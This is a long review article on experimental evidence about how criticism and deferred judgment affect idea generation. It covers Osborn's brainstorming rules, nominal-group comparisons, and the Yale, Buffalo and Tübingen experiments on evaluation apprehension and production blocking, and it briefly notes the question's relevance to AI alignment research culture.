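# Experimental evidence on how criticism affects idea generation and creativity

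## The rule against criticism and how its effects are measured

Social and organizational psychologists who study criticism and idea generation want to know whether a person who offers an unfinished idea should hear its faults at once, later, or not at all. Criticism here means a negative evaluation of an idea or its author, voiced by another person. Psychologists have run experiments on the question since the late 1950s, and many of the early ones tested the advice of Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive who told groups to hold back criticism until they had finished producing ideas.

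Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, have their own reason to ask how criticism affects idea generation. Newcomers who propose a method there often meet immediate attempts to break it, which is understandable because a safety method with an unnoticed flaw can do real harm. But nobody in the field can tell from experience how many ideas this habit prevents.

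### Osborn's rules

Osborn was a partner in the New York agency BBDO. In 1939, a year in which the agency's profits collapsed, he began to hold meetings at which staff did nothing but think up ideas, and the participants took to calling them brainstorm sessions. He set out the method in *Your Creative Power* (1948). Challenger, in *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm*, reprints its four rules, which in paraphrase run:

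1. Members withhold all criticism of ideas until the next day.
2. Members welcome wild ideas, because toning an idea down is easier than thinking one up.
3. Members aim for quantity, because a longer list is likelier to contain a winner.
4. Members improve and combine one another's ideas as well as adding their own.

Osborn described a 90-minute session in which ten people came up with 87 ideas for the opening of a new drugstore. He said that many were useless and a few were brilliant.

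*Alex Osborn on judgement in creative* (2017), an edited version of a chapter from the 1948 book, gives Osborn's reasons for keeping judgment out of idea sessions. He thought that judging and inventing both take analysis and synthesis but need opposite moods. Judging means looking for what is wrong, while inventing takes enough hope to carry on with a crude first version, as Edison did with his first lamps. Because school and daily life train people far more in judging than in inventing, they tend to judge early, and "premature judgment may douse our creative flames". *Brainstorming*, Grossman's 1984 guide for trainers, attributes another argument to Osborn, that an idea's own worth matters less than the other ideas it may prompt in its author or the rest of the group. If that is right, a group that rejects a poor idea early also loses any ideas it would have led to.

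Producing ideas first and evaluating them only afterwards is called deferred judgment. Osborn postponed criticism rather than abolishing it. Sosa (2020), in *Retrospective and Prospective of the Study of Design Creativity*, notes that the 1963 edition of Osborn's *Applied Imagination* describes the product of a session as a checklist of leads to be "subsequently evaluated and further processed", with a practical test as the surest form of evaluation. Osborn also wanted people to work alone before and after the session. But he was strict about the order of the two steps, and did not consider a meeting a brainstorming session unless it deferred judgment. Evidence that criticism improves ideas would therefore count against him only if the criticism came during the session rather than on the following day.

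Deferred judgment also applies to members' judgments of their own ideas, which people may not be able to suspend. Grossman suspected that the instruction backfires because people judge an idea and push the judgment away at the same time, until ideas stop coming. He would rather have people judge differently, by asking where an idea leads and what would follow if it were true. He offers no data showing that the instruction stops ideas, but the worry is fair. Susan Mason, who teaches organizational communication at Hamilton College, similarly argues in Challenger's article that Osborn was probably naive to think that people can switch off their self-censorship.

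### The claim about groups, and the nominal group

In the 1957 edition of *Applied Imagination*, Osborn claimed that an ordinary person who follows his rules will produce "twice as many ideas" in a group as he would alone (quoted in Diehl and Stroebe, 1987, *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*).

Puccio and Holinger (2022), in *Alex F. Osborn*, defend Osborn by arguing that he never claimed a group would outperform the same number of people working separately. They cite the 1963 edition, where he recommends group sessions only as a supplement to individual work. That edition is more cautious, but the 1957 sentence does imply the stronger claim. If four people would each think of ten ideas alone but twenty in a group, the group would produce up to eighty ideas, while their separate lists would total at most forty. Even with a good deal of overlap among the eighty, the group should have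 more distinct ideas.

Testing Osborn's claim requires a suitable comparison, because four people meeting together will usually produce more ideas than one person working alone, even if the meeting didn't help. Researchers therefore compare the real group with a nominal group, made up of the same number of people working alone, and pool the nominal group's ideas after removing duplicates. If four people write ten ideas each and twelve of the forty repeat an idea already on the pooled list, the nominal group scores 28. Diehl and Stroebe explain that this is the score to expect from a real group if talking to one another neither helped nor hurt. Taylor, Berry and Block made this comparison in 1958, in the first test of Osborn's claim, and found that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real groups.

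Sosa objects that the comparison is unfair because four people working alone for twelve minutes have 48 minutes in which to voice ideas, whereas a group of four must share twelve. He is right about speaking time, but the two arrangements take the same working time, which is what matters to a manager deciding whether to call a meeting. Waiting for a turn is also one of the ways a meeting may do harm (psychologists call the resulting loss production blocking), so a comparison that removed it would make meetings look more productive than they are. His objection to how the sessions were run is stronger, because laboratory groups usually met without the trained leader and advance notice of the problem that Osborn prescribed. Their results therefore apply to a less complete procedure than his.

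In the standard design, people in real groups and people working alone receive the same four rules, including the instruction to defer judgment. The gap between them therefore measures the effect of meeting. Even a large gap in favour of working alone doesn't show whether the rule against criticism helps, hurts or does nothing. To measure the rule's effect, an experimenter has to vary the criticism.

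### Four things that go by the name of criticism

What to vary is less clear than it sounds, because studies under this heading have dealt with at least four different conditions.

In a 1980 experiment described by Diehl and Stroebe, Maginn and Harris told people who were brainstorming alone that three judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas. The judges said nothing to them. This set-up is meant to produce evaluation apprehension, a worry about being judged that may lead people to withhold ideas. If evaluation apprehension explains poor results in groups, members should withhold their more original ideas in particular, even under Osborn's rules, because a ban on voicing criticism does not stop anyone from thinking it. A recording of the session cannot show whether a person withheld an idea or never had it, so Diehl and Stroebe asked their participants afterwards whether they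 had suggested everything that came to mind. However, people who were too shy to share an idea in the session may also be too shy to admit on a questionnaire that they withheld it.

In some experiments, researchers tell group members that they may debate and criticize each other's ideas, but don't require them to. The members may hardly criticize at all. They may also relax because they have one rule fewer to break. The results therefore show the effect of the instruction rather than of criticism itself, unless the researchers also recorded what the members said to each other.

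Participants can also receive actual criticism, hearing or reading that their idea is bad. Experimenters can deliver it through a confederate, a helper who poses as an ordinary participant, or through a written verdict on the work. The written verdict is one form of feedback intervention, meaning information about a person's task performance given by someone or something else. This condition is the closest to what happens to the newcomer with a proposal, and its effects depend heavily on who gives the criticism, how early they give it, and whether it targets the idea or the person.

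The fourth concept is the climate of the session. "The spirit of a brainstorm session can make or break it", Osborn wrote in 1948, as quoted in Innovation Origins' *The value of a good brainstorm*. The modern term is psychological safety, the shared belief of a team's members that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or proposing an odd idea. Members of a safe team may still criticise each other often, because nobody expects to lose standing by it. In an unsafe team, evaluation apprehension may be high even when everyone is politely silent. A finding about climate therefore cannot be treated as a finding about criticism, and the same applies to any other two of the four concepts.

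### What counts as a better result

The most common outcome measure is fluency, the number of different ideas produced. Fluency is easy to measure and reliable. When two of Diehl and Stroebe's assistants separately counted the ideas on a sample of tapes, their counts correlated at .94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Originality, meaning how rare or novel an idea is, takes more work to measure. Researchers can count how often each idea turns up across all participants and credit the rare ones, or they can have judges rate novelty. Judges also rate quality, and researchers can turn these ratings into a group score in several ways.

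Suppose two groups look for ways to bring more people into a public library, and judges rate each idea from 1 to 10. Group A has ten ideas, with ratings of 7, 7, 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Group B has five, rated 9, 6, 6, 5 and 4.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (number of different ideas) | 10 | 5 |
| Total quality (sum of ratings) | 48 | 30 |
| Number of good ideas (rated 7 or more) | 3 | 1 |
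| Average quality | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Quality of the best idea | 7 | 9 |

Group A produced more ideas, but Group B produced the best one. Which group did better depends on what the library wants. If it can try only one idea, it is better off with Group B.

The results of actual studies also depend on the choice of measure. Of the studies Diehl and Stroebe reviewed, six added up the quality ratings, and in all six nominal groups scored higher than real groups. This nearly repeats the result for fluency, since a longer list almost always has a larger sum. Average quality, number of good ideas and number of original ideas showed no consistent pattern, sometimes not even within one study. Diehl and Stroebe preferred to count good ideas because brainstorming is supposed to produce more of them. The rating scale can also bias the results. Challenger complains that a well-known 1963 study scored ideas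 on a "Probability Scale" from 0 to 4, although Osborn had asked for crazy ideas at that stage and plausible ones later.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), think most of this literature has measured the wrong thing. Organizations want a few great ideas, but earlier research looked at the number of ideas or their average quality. In their theory, the quality of the best ideas a group identifies depends on how many ideas it generates, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can tell the good ones from the bad.

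The first three fit into a simple formula. If the ratings follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s* (the usual measure of spread), and the ideas are independent of each other, the expected rating of the best of *n* ideas is

best = *m* + *c* × *s*,

where *c* grows slowly with *n*: about 1.54 for ten ideas and 1.87 for twenty. Let the average be 5 and the standard deviation 2. Twenty ideas then give an expected best of 8.7, and ten ideas give 8.1, so halving the list costs surprisingly little. Now imagine that criticism during the session halves the list but weeds out weak ideas and lifts the average to 6. The expected best rises to 9.1, and criticism has paid off even though the group lost half its ideas. But imagine that it also frightens people away from odd suggestions, so that the standard deviation falls to 1.5. The expected best drops to 8.3, below where the uncritical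 group stood. The numbers are invented, and real ideas are not independent, since members build on each other. Still, they show why a fall in fluency cannot settle whether criticism does damage, and why a rise in average quality cannot settle that it helps.

The formula does not include the ability to tell good ideas from bad, which is where one would expect criticism to help. An experiment that ends once the ideas are written down cannot detect any such benefit.

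### Comparing and combining studies

Experiments in this field differ in their tasks and time limits, so a gap of five ideas may be large in one and trivial in another. To compare results, researchers use the effect size *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If groups that defer judgment average 40 ideas, groups that hear criticism average 35, and the standard deviation within each condition is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the deferring groups score above the average criticised group. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't show whether a difference matters in practice. The sign of *d* depends on which mean the researcher subtracts from which. A large *d* for fluency, the number of ideas produced, doesn't show that the ideas differ in quality.

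A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of one question. The analyst computes an effect size for each study and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. If a small experiment finds a *d* of 0.6 and a large one with four times the weight finds 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.2, compared with a simple average of 0.35. The analyst then checks whether the results vary more than chance would explain. If they do, the analyst looks for differences between the studies that might explain the variation, such as who gave the criticism or what kind of task it concerned.

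Meta-analysis tends to overstate average effects because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. A greater concern for research on criticism is that the pooled studies may address different questions. Combining studies in which silent judges watched from behind a mirror with studies in which people heard that their work was poor could produce a precise average that describes neither situation.

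## The first tests of deferred judgment, 1958 to the 1960s

Donald Taylor, a psychologist at Yale, ran the 1958 test of Osborn's claim with two graduate students, Paul Berry and Clifford Block. Wattendorf (1977) describes the experiment in detail in *Brainstorming to Increase Alternative Generation*, a master's thesis for the US Army's staff college.

### The Yale experiment

The participants were 96 undergraduates from a course that Taylor taught. Half of them worked in twelve groups of four. The other half worked alone, and the experimenters later sorted them at random into twelve nominal groups of four. Members of the real groups already knew each other and had practice in small-group discussion, which should have helped them. Everyone received Osborn's four rules and then had twelve minutes for each of three problems:

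1. How could the United States attract more European tourists?
2. What benefits or difficulties would follow if everyone born after 1960 had an extra thumb on each hand?
3. How could schools keep up the standard of teaching when enrolment was growing faster than the supply of teachers?

Participants had twelve minutes to speak their ideas into a recording machine. They were falling silent for long stretches by the end, so the experimenters thought the time was sufficient.

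On the tourists problem, the nominal groups averaged 68.3 different ideas and the real groups 38.4. Nominal groups also produced clearly more ideas on the other two problems. They had more unique ideas, which Taylor and his students defined as ideas that only one of the 24 groups suggested. Their total scores were also higher when judges rated each idea on five-step scales for qualities such as feasibility and effectiveness.

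Most of this advantage in originality and quality came from the longer lists of the students who worked alone. Their ideas were not reliably better, one for one, than those of the real groups. When the experimenters adjusted for the number of ideas, the real and nominal groups no longer differed on the tourists and teachers problems. On the thumbs problem, after the same adjustment, the real groups had more unique ideas and the nominal groups had better-rated ones.

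In 1963 Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad repeated the comparison with 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff, each of whom worked both alone and in a group of four. Both professions produced more ideas alone, with no loss of quality, although the experimenters had expected group work to help the advertisers and hinder the scientists.

Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such comparisons, including the Yale study. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, which included all 17 comparisons with three or more people but only one of the five with pairs. The other four showed no difference. The loss evidently grows with group size, as one would expect if members lose ideas while they wait to speak.

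The tally makes the results look slightly more consistent than they were, because it includes only the second of two experiments that Thomas Bouchard published in 1969. In the first, according to Wattendorf, nominal groups averaged 39.3 ideas on the tourists problem and real groups 35.3, a difference that was not significant. Bouchard's solitary participants wrote their ideas down and had only ten minutes, and he suspected that writing had slowed them. But Rotter and Portugal, who also had everyone write but allowed sixteen minutes, again found about twice as many ideas in the nominal groups. The size of the gap clearly depends on procedure, though its direction is well established.

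The Yale experiment did not test the rule against criticism, since every participant worked under it. Taylor and his students worded their conclusion to reflect this, writing that "group participation when using brainstorming inhibits creative thinking".

### The Buffalo experiments

Experiments at the University of Buffalo were the first to vary the instruction. Students there could take a semester course in creative problem solving that included practice in brainstorming. One of the experimenters, Sidney Parnes, later became Osborn's partner in developing the method (Byron, 2012, *Creative reflections on brainstorming*), so he was not a disinterested tester.

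Meadow, Parnes and Reese (1959) had students in the last two weeks of the course list uses for a coat hanger and a broom, once under brainstorming instructions and once under instructions to produce only good ideas. The students produced significantly more good ideas when brainstorming. Ruh (1967), in *The Effects of Brainstorming Instructions and Cohesiveness on Group Problem Solving*, adds that brainstorming yielded more good ideas when it came first than when it came second. Perhaps students who started with the other instructions were still somewhat cautious when they brainstormed.

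These students had spent months learning and practising the method under test, so they knew which instruction was supposed to work. Parnes and Meadow partly addressed this problem in a second experiment in 1959, which included people who had never taken the course. The brainstorming instruction told participants to aim for quantity and withhold all judgment of their ideas, while the comparison instruction again asked for good ideas only. Untrained people also produced more good ideas under the brainstorming instruction, and training produced a further gain.

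A rater scored each idea from 1 to 3 for uniqueness and from 1 to 3 for value, and called it good if the scores totaled at least 5. A good idea therefore needed a 3 on one scale and at least a 2 on the other. Using a hanger to hang up a coat would fail because it scores only 1 for uniqueness, and a bizarre, useless idea would fail because it scores only 1 for value. This rule is a sensible guard against the complaint that brainstorming merely adds silly ideas, but the outcome was still the number of good ideas, and a longer list gives more chances to pass the threshold.

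In a third study, Meadow and Parnes compared students who took the course with two matched groups who did not. Those who took it improved more in how many uses they could think of for everyday objects, and in how many of those uses raters scored highly. When inventing titles for a story, they gained in number but not in quality. Ruh raises two objections. The course was an elective, so the students who chose it may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for. It also gave them a term's practice in producing unusual answers, and later research showed that such practice alone raises scores on such tests.

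### What the instruction changed

Parnes and Meadow's second experiment is the strongest of the three because it does not depend on training. But the brainstorming instructions differed from the alternative in at least two ways, since they told participants both to defer judgment and to produce as many ideas as possible. Either instruction could have lengthened the lists.

The comparison instruction also makes the gap hard to interpret. People asked for only good ideas must judge each idea before writing it down, and will leave out the ones they doubt. Without a third group given only the problem, one can't tell how much of the gap came from brainstorming raising output and how much from the other instruction lowering it.

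The participants also worked alone, according to both Ruh and Wattendorf, although Byron describes the Buffalo studies as comparisons between groups. No one was there to criticize them, so the ban on criticism could only affect how they judged their own ideas. The experiments therefore support Osborn's claim that judging while inventing reduces the number of good ideas, at least in tasks involving coat hangers and brooms, but they provide no evidence about the effect of criticism from other people.

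Two studies that Ruh reviews show that deferred judgment was not needed to get the Buffalo result. In 1964 Gerlach handed out six versions of the hanger problem at random, each with a different instruction. People told to be creative and original gave as many high-quality answers as people given the brainstorming instruction. Johnson and colleagues (1967) found that people required to produce as many solutions as possible came up with more good ones, and more poor ones, than people required to produce only one. The explanation is that one person's ideas vary widely in quality, so the first is seldom the best, and anything that makes people continue will usually lead to better ones.

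Quantity and quality are also strongly related in groups. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005), a study of 69 groups of three to eight people, reports a correlation of .893 between them, which the researchers took as support for Osborn. The correlation supports his third rule, to aim for a long list, but not his first, to withhold criticism, because a group could produce an equally long list in some other way.

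### Real groups with and without the rules

Ruh, then a master's student at Michigan State University, tested whether groups that followed Osborn's rules did better than groups that did not. He divided 128 male students into 32 groups of four and gave each group ten minutes for each of five problems. Half of the groups consisted of members of the same fraternity so that he could also compare close-knit groups with looser ones.

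Sixteen groups received the brainstorming instruction, which was to be as original as possible, to forget about quality because only quantity would count, to combine and modify ideas, and not to fear silly suggestions. Above all, they were not to "judge or evaluate your own ideas or those of the other members". The other sixteen were told that the problems had many possible solutions and that they should present the best ones they could. Ruh rated the solutions on a seven-point scale without knowing which groups had produced them, and classed those rated 5 or higher as superior.

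| Problem | Ideas, with the rules | Ideas, without | Superior ideas, with the rules | Superior ideas, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions from a chart | 8.3 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Sentences from four given words | 36.8 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Titles for a story | 47.9 | 33.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Effects of abolishing student rules | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Captions for a cartoon | 39.2 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

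The groups with the rules produced significantly more ideas on all five problems, but they produced a significantly higher number of superior ideas only when inventing titles. Ruh concluded that his results cast considerable doubt on brainstorming as a source of originality.

The results look more like a moderate benefit that the study was too small to confirm than like no benefit. The difference in superior ideas favoured the rules on all five problems, with effect sizes (*d*) from about 0.3 to 1.0, and a test with sixteen groups in each condition will often miss effects of that size. The five results are not independent, however, because the same groups tackled every problem.

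Most of the benefit again came from producing more ideas. Over all five problems, groups with the rules averaged about 143 ideas, 15 of them superior, while groups without the rules averaged about 100, 9 of them superior. If the number of ideas had been the only difference, the groups with the rules would have had about 13 superior ideas. Average quality also gives little sign that the rules changed the kind of idea people had. It was higher with the rules for story titles, higher without them for sentences, and about the same for the other problems.

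In Ruh's groups, people could hear criticism from one another, which was impossible in the Buffalo experiments. But Ruh's instruction banned criticism and also demanded quantity and originality, and Gerlach had already found that asking for originality could improve quality as much as brainstorming. Ruh taped the sessions but scored only the solutions, not how often members criticized each other. If criticism was rare in the second set of groups, the ban gave the first set little extra protection.

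Bouchard's second experiment of 1969 came closer to comparing critical and uncritical discussion. He gave the thumbs and teachers problems to groups of four that brainstormed and to groups that used what he called critical problem solving. From this and his other work, he concluded that brainstorming was only slightly better.

### Separating the goals from the ban

Robert Litchfield (2008), a management researcher, took up the problem of the combined instruction and proposed treating brainstorming as a form of goal setting. In this view, Osborn's rules give people goals, and experimenters should compare those goals with other goals rather than with no instruction at all.

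His next paper, *Brainstorming Rules as Assigned Goals*, contained two such experiments, which a 2012 blog post of the same title summarizes. The rules alone produced no more ideas than a vague request for quantity. They helped when Litchfield added them to a specific and difficult goal, such as 30 ideas in ten minutes. The first result fits the suspicion that the demand for quantity caused much of the increase in ideas in the Buffalo experiments. The second is more favourable to Osborn, because something in the rules must have helped people already trying hard to reach a number. It could have been the ban on criticism, the welcome for wild ideas or the advice to build on earlier ones.

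Goals can also raise originality directly. In *Directing idea generation using brainstorming with specific novelty goals*, Litchfield, Fan and Brown (2011) gave students a specific, difficult goal for the novelty of their ideas. Students committed to the goal, with or without the brainstorming rules, had more novel and creative ideas than students given only the rules. The researchers controlled for the number of ideas, so longer lists do not explain the gain. Asking plainly for original proposals seems to be at least as good a first step toward getting them as forbidding criticism.

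Testing the ban on criticism by itself requires changing that rule and keeping the other three. Feinberg and Nemeth (2008) did this in *The "Rules" of Brainstorming*, with 141 students at a west-coast university. Groups of three had twenty minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area, while a confederate silently wrote down their ideas. Four sets of groups read instructions to state any idea however wild, aim for a large quantity and build on others' ideas. For half of these groups, the list began "Do not debate or criticize one another's ideas". For the other half, it began "Debate, even criticize, one another's ideas". A fifth set received no list, although the experimenter had told everyone to come up with as many ideas as possible.

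Two coders rated every idea for originality and feasibility, and Feinberg and Nemeth averaged the two ratings into a creativity score. Groups forbidden to criticize and groups invited to criticize did not differ significantly in the number of ideas they produced, the average creativity of those ideas, the creativity of their best three, or the number of ideas they had among the top 2 per cent.

Half of the lists of instructions were headed "rules" and half "suggestions", and the experimenter stressed the distinction aloud. Ideas from the groups given suggestions were more creative on average than those from the groups given rules, and their best ideas were also more creative. The statistical evidence for these differences is weak (*p* = .05 and .04), and neither set of groups differed reliably from the groups without a list. Feinberg and Nemeth's claim that rules impair creativity therefore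 goes beyond their data.

Their null result for the ban is also uncertain. They compared about eighteen groups with the ban to about eighteen without it, and an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of *d* = 0.5 about seven times in ten. A small or medium effect in either direction remains quite possible. The experimenter also left the room during the session, and the confederate recorded ideas but not criticisms, so it is unknown how much the groups allowed to criticize did so.

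## Fear of evaluation against waiting one's turn, the Tübingen experiments

By the mid-1980s psychologists had good evidence that groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. They had three explanations: evaluation apprehension (fear of being judged), production blocking (having to wait for a turn to speak) and free riding (making less effort because nobody will know who contributed what and the others will probably come up with enough).

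The group loss might be caused by fear of judgment, which may make people hold back ideas even when criticism is banned. But if people are only waiting for their turn to speak, the loss has nothing to do with judgment.

Older studies could not separate the explanations. In 1970 Bouchard and Hare compared groups of five, seven and nine people and found that the gap between real and nominal groups widened as the groups got larger. People in a larger group wait longer for their turn, but they also have more people to be embarrassed in front of and to leave the work to. In 1974 Street had people brainstorm alone, side by side without interacting, or together, and only those who worked together produced fewer ideas. Osten (1992), in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, takes this as evidence that people fear evaluation by other group members.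 But the people who worked together were also the only ones who had to take turns, so blocking explains the result equally well.

Diehl and Stroebe, psychologists at the University of Tübingen in West Germany, tried to separate the explanations with four experiments, published in 1987. All participants received Osborn's rules and spoke their ideas into a microphone for 15 minutes per topic.

### Free riding

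People sometimes free ride when they think up ideas. Harkins and Petty showed this in 1982 by having group members write uses for an object on cards and drop them into a common box, so that nobody could trace a card to its author. Members who believed each had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed they all had the same one, presumably because they thought their own contribution was harder to replace. But Harkins and Petty did not compare real groups with nominal ones, so they could not say whether free riding causes the gap between them.

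In Experiment 1, 48 boys from a Tübingen high school, aged 15 to 17, suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters told half the boys that each boy's output would be compared with someone else's, and the other half that only the pooled output of four would be looked at.

Individual scoring did not bring the real groups up to the level of the nominal ones, as it should have if free riding explained the gap. It raised the real groups from 23.7 ideas to 32.3 and the nominal groups from 64.7 to 84.3. Even with individual scoring, real groups produced only half as many ideas as nominal groups with pooled scoring. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that the boys had little to gain from free riding, because offering an idea takes hardly any effort and they had to stay for the full 15 minutes anyway.

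This was the only one of the four experiments in which assistants rated the ideas. Average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly between conditions, but nominal groups had more good ideas than interacting groups, both with individual scoring (13.3 versus 3.0) and with pooled scoring (5.7 versus 2.0). The number of good ideas correlated at .82 with the total number, and Diehl and Stroebe decided that further ratings were not worth the effort. That was reasonable for a study of why groups produce fewer ideas, but it makes the effects of evaluation in the later experiments harder to interpret.

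### Evaluation of people working alone

The best evidence against evaluation apprehension at the time was Maginn and Harris's 1980 experiment. They told some participants that judges were behind a one-way mirror and others that judges would listen to the tape the following week. Neither warning reduced the number of ideas, but they thought that judges outside the room might not have been threatening enough.

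Diehl and Stroebe doubted this, since earlier research had shown that a threat of evaluation can affect people even without an audience. They blamed the two topics. The thumbs problem from the Yale experiment was so silly that participants competed to give silly answers, and the question of how to save petrol was uncontroversial. People should have more reason to censor themselves when an idea might reveal ignorance or unpopular politics.

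To test this, they had 36 male psychology students brainstorm alone in Experiment 2. Half worked on how to reduce the number of guest workers and how to increase economic growth, two topics that went against most students' opinions. The other half worked on improving life in the suburbs and entertainment on television. A third of the students knew only that they were speaking into a microphone. Another third heard that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality. The rest sat in front of a video camera and heard that fellow students would watch the tape in social psychology classes.

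| Topic | No evaluation | Evaluation by peers | Evaluation by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 45.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Guest workers | 32.7 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| Suburbs | 62.7 | 36.5 | 31.3 |
| Television | 45.2 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| Average | 46.5 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

Students who expected evaluation produced about 45 per cent fewer ideas than the others. The effect is very large (*d* is about 1.3), but with so few students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1.

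The drop was about the same on controversial topics (44 per cent) as on the others (45 per cent), so the results do not support Diehl and Stroebe's explanation of why Maginn and Harris had found no effect. Osten points out that Maginn and Harris checked whether participants had understood the instructions but not whether they felt evaluated, so their warnings may not have worried anyone. But in the Tübingen questionnaire, too, students who expected evaluation said they felt as much at ease as the rest.

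Experiment 2 is therefore good evidence that expected evaluation reduces output and weaker evidence that fear is the reason. Students who heard that judges would rate quality may instead have aimed for quality and left out weak ideas, as the Buffalo students had to when the experimenters asked for good ideas only. Diehl and Stroebe thought that expecting evaluation made students worry about the quality of their ideas and censor them. This would explain why individual scoring had raised output in Experiment 1, where the boys knew the experimenter wanted quantity. However, the students in front of the camera had heard nothing about quality ratings, and their output fell just as far, so an explicit demand for quality cannot fully explain the drop.

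On average, each student who expected evaluation came up with about twenty fewer ideas per topic, and nobody knows what the missing ideas would have been like. The evaluation did little harm if they were mostly weak, and may have reduced the work of sorting through ideas later, but the loss was serious if they were the odd and original ones.

### Evaluation and the gap between groups and individuals

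Experiment 3 extended the study of evaluation to groups. Sixty-four psychology students, half of them women, worked on the guest-worker topic from Experiment 1, either alone or in groups of four, with individual or pooled scoring. Half of the students had both the judges and the camera.

| | Individual scoring | Pooled scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal groups, no evaluation | 102 | 82 |
| Nominal groups, evaluation | 66 | 78 |
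| Real groups, no evaluation | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| Real groups, evaluation | 40 | 36 |

Evaluation seems to inhibit people only when they are judged individually. It cut the output of nominal groups by 35 per cent and that of real groups by 24 per cent when members were scored individually, but made almost no difference when scores were pooled.

Findings like these don't show that groups do badly because their members fear evaluation. Such fear can sharply reduce what a person produces, but it explains why groups produce less than individuals only if group members are more apprehensive than people working alone, and by a large enough margin. In Experiment 3, students who worked alone with judges and a camera still produced more ideas than groups with neither, by 66 to 52.5 with individual scoring and by 78 to 34.5 with pooled scoring.

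Diehl and Stroebe also tested more directly whether evaluation apprehension causes the group loss. If being in a group already makes people apprehensive, adding judges should reduce the output of groups less than that of people working alone, who start out relaxed. Averaged over both kinds of scoring, evaluation reduced output by 20 ideas in nominal groups and 5.5 in real groups. This difference fits the prediction but was not significant, which is unsurprising with only two groups in each of the eight conditions. Taken at face value, it would mean that evaluation apprehension causes about 30 per cent of the loss, but the results are compatible with it causing none or most of it.

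The test has two other weaknesses. It relies on members of ordinary groups already being about as apprehensive as they can get, as Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge. If they are not, judges could make them perform worse, just as they could with people working alone. The experimenters also did not assign students to conditions fully at random, because they tested students individually when fewer than four turned up for a group session.

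Osten ran a larger test with 171 American students in groups of three, who worked on the extra-thumbs problem and on uses for a brick. Some groups heard that the experimenters would observe and videotape them. These students felt more evaluated than the others (4.46 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale), but their groups produced about as many ideas. Osten thought the evaluation might have been too mild or the topics too harmless. He also noticed that the students felt the experimenters were evaluating their group more than them as individuals, although the instructions had stressed individual performance. If so, his result agrees with the pooled-scoring half of Experiment 3.

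### Waiting for a turn

Face-to-face groups can't easily avoid taking turns, so in Experiment 4 Diehl and Stroebe introduced turn-taking among people working alone. Sixty psychology students, in sets of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, the four students sat in separate rooms, each with a green light for the student in that room and a red light for each of the other three. When a student spoke, a sensor in the microphone switched on that student's light in every room. The light went off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

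In two of these conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off. Groups in one condition had earphones and could hear what the others said. Groups in the other had no earphones, so students waited their turn without hearing one another's ideas. A third condition also had lights, but the experimenters told students to ignore them and speak whenever they liked. In the remaining two conditions, students worked either as an ordinary group in one room or alone without lights.

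| Condition | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | yes | yes | 55.7 |
| Lights and earphones | yes | yes | 37.7 |
| Lights, no earphones | yes | no | 45.7 |
| Lights to be ignored | no | no | 102.7 |
| Alone, no lights | no | no | 106.0 |

Students who had to wait their turn averaged 46 ideas per four people, and students who did not averaged 104. Whether students had to wait accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between the five conditions. Nobody in the other rooms could hear the students with lights but no earphones, so they had no reason to fear one another's opinion, but they still produced less than half as many ideas as the students who ignored the lights. Production blocking alone can evidently cause a loss as large as the one in real groups.

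The experiment is less informative about how much fear adds. Removing the earphones raised output by 8 ideas, a small part of the 65-idea gap between the students with earphones and those who ignored the lights. The gain was not significant, but with three groups per condition the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 23 ideas to a gain of 39. All the students knew that the experimenters would score them individually. This kept free riding from distorting the comparison, but the experiment therefore cannot show how much free riding contributes in ordinary groups.

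It was less clear why waiting reduces the flow of ideas so much. The ordinary groups had enough time, since they talked for only 73 per cent of their sessions. Listening to others was not the main problem either, because students without earphones did nearly as badly as students with them. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and cannot develop new ones while holding on to old ones. They also offered a motivational explanation, that someone alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the silence, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

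Later work supported the explanation that waiting interferes with thinking. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) simulated the long and unpredictable delays that occur in lively meetings, using individuals working alone at computer terminals. Long delays disrupted how people organized their search for ideas, and unpredictable delays made the search less flexible.

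If blocking is the main cause, groups should recover when members no longer have to take turns. Osten found that three-person groups produced significantly more ideas when each member wrote on a separate form than when they shared one. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, report that the loss disappears when members exchange ideas through computers or written notes. Members can still read and silently judge each other's ideas in both cases, so the recovery is further evidence that fear of evaluation is not the main cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because writing an idea down may also feel less exposed than saying it aloud.

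*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups: A Meta-Analytic Integration* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) also found a smaller productivity loss in studies where people wrote their ideas than in those where they spoke them onto tape. But the loss was larger when the experimenter stayed in the room, as one would expect if evaluation also matters. The studies differed in other ways, so these comparisons can only suggest a cause. Rietzschel and Nijstad conclude that blocking is the most important cause, with lack of effort and fear of negative evaluation as lesser ones.

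### How far the results reach

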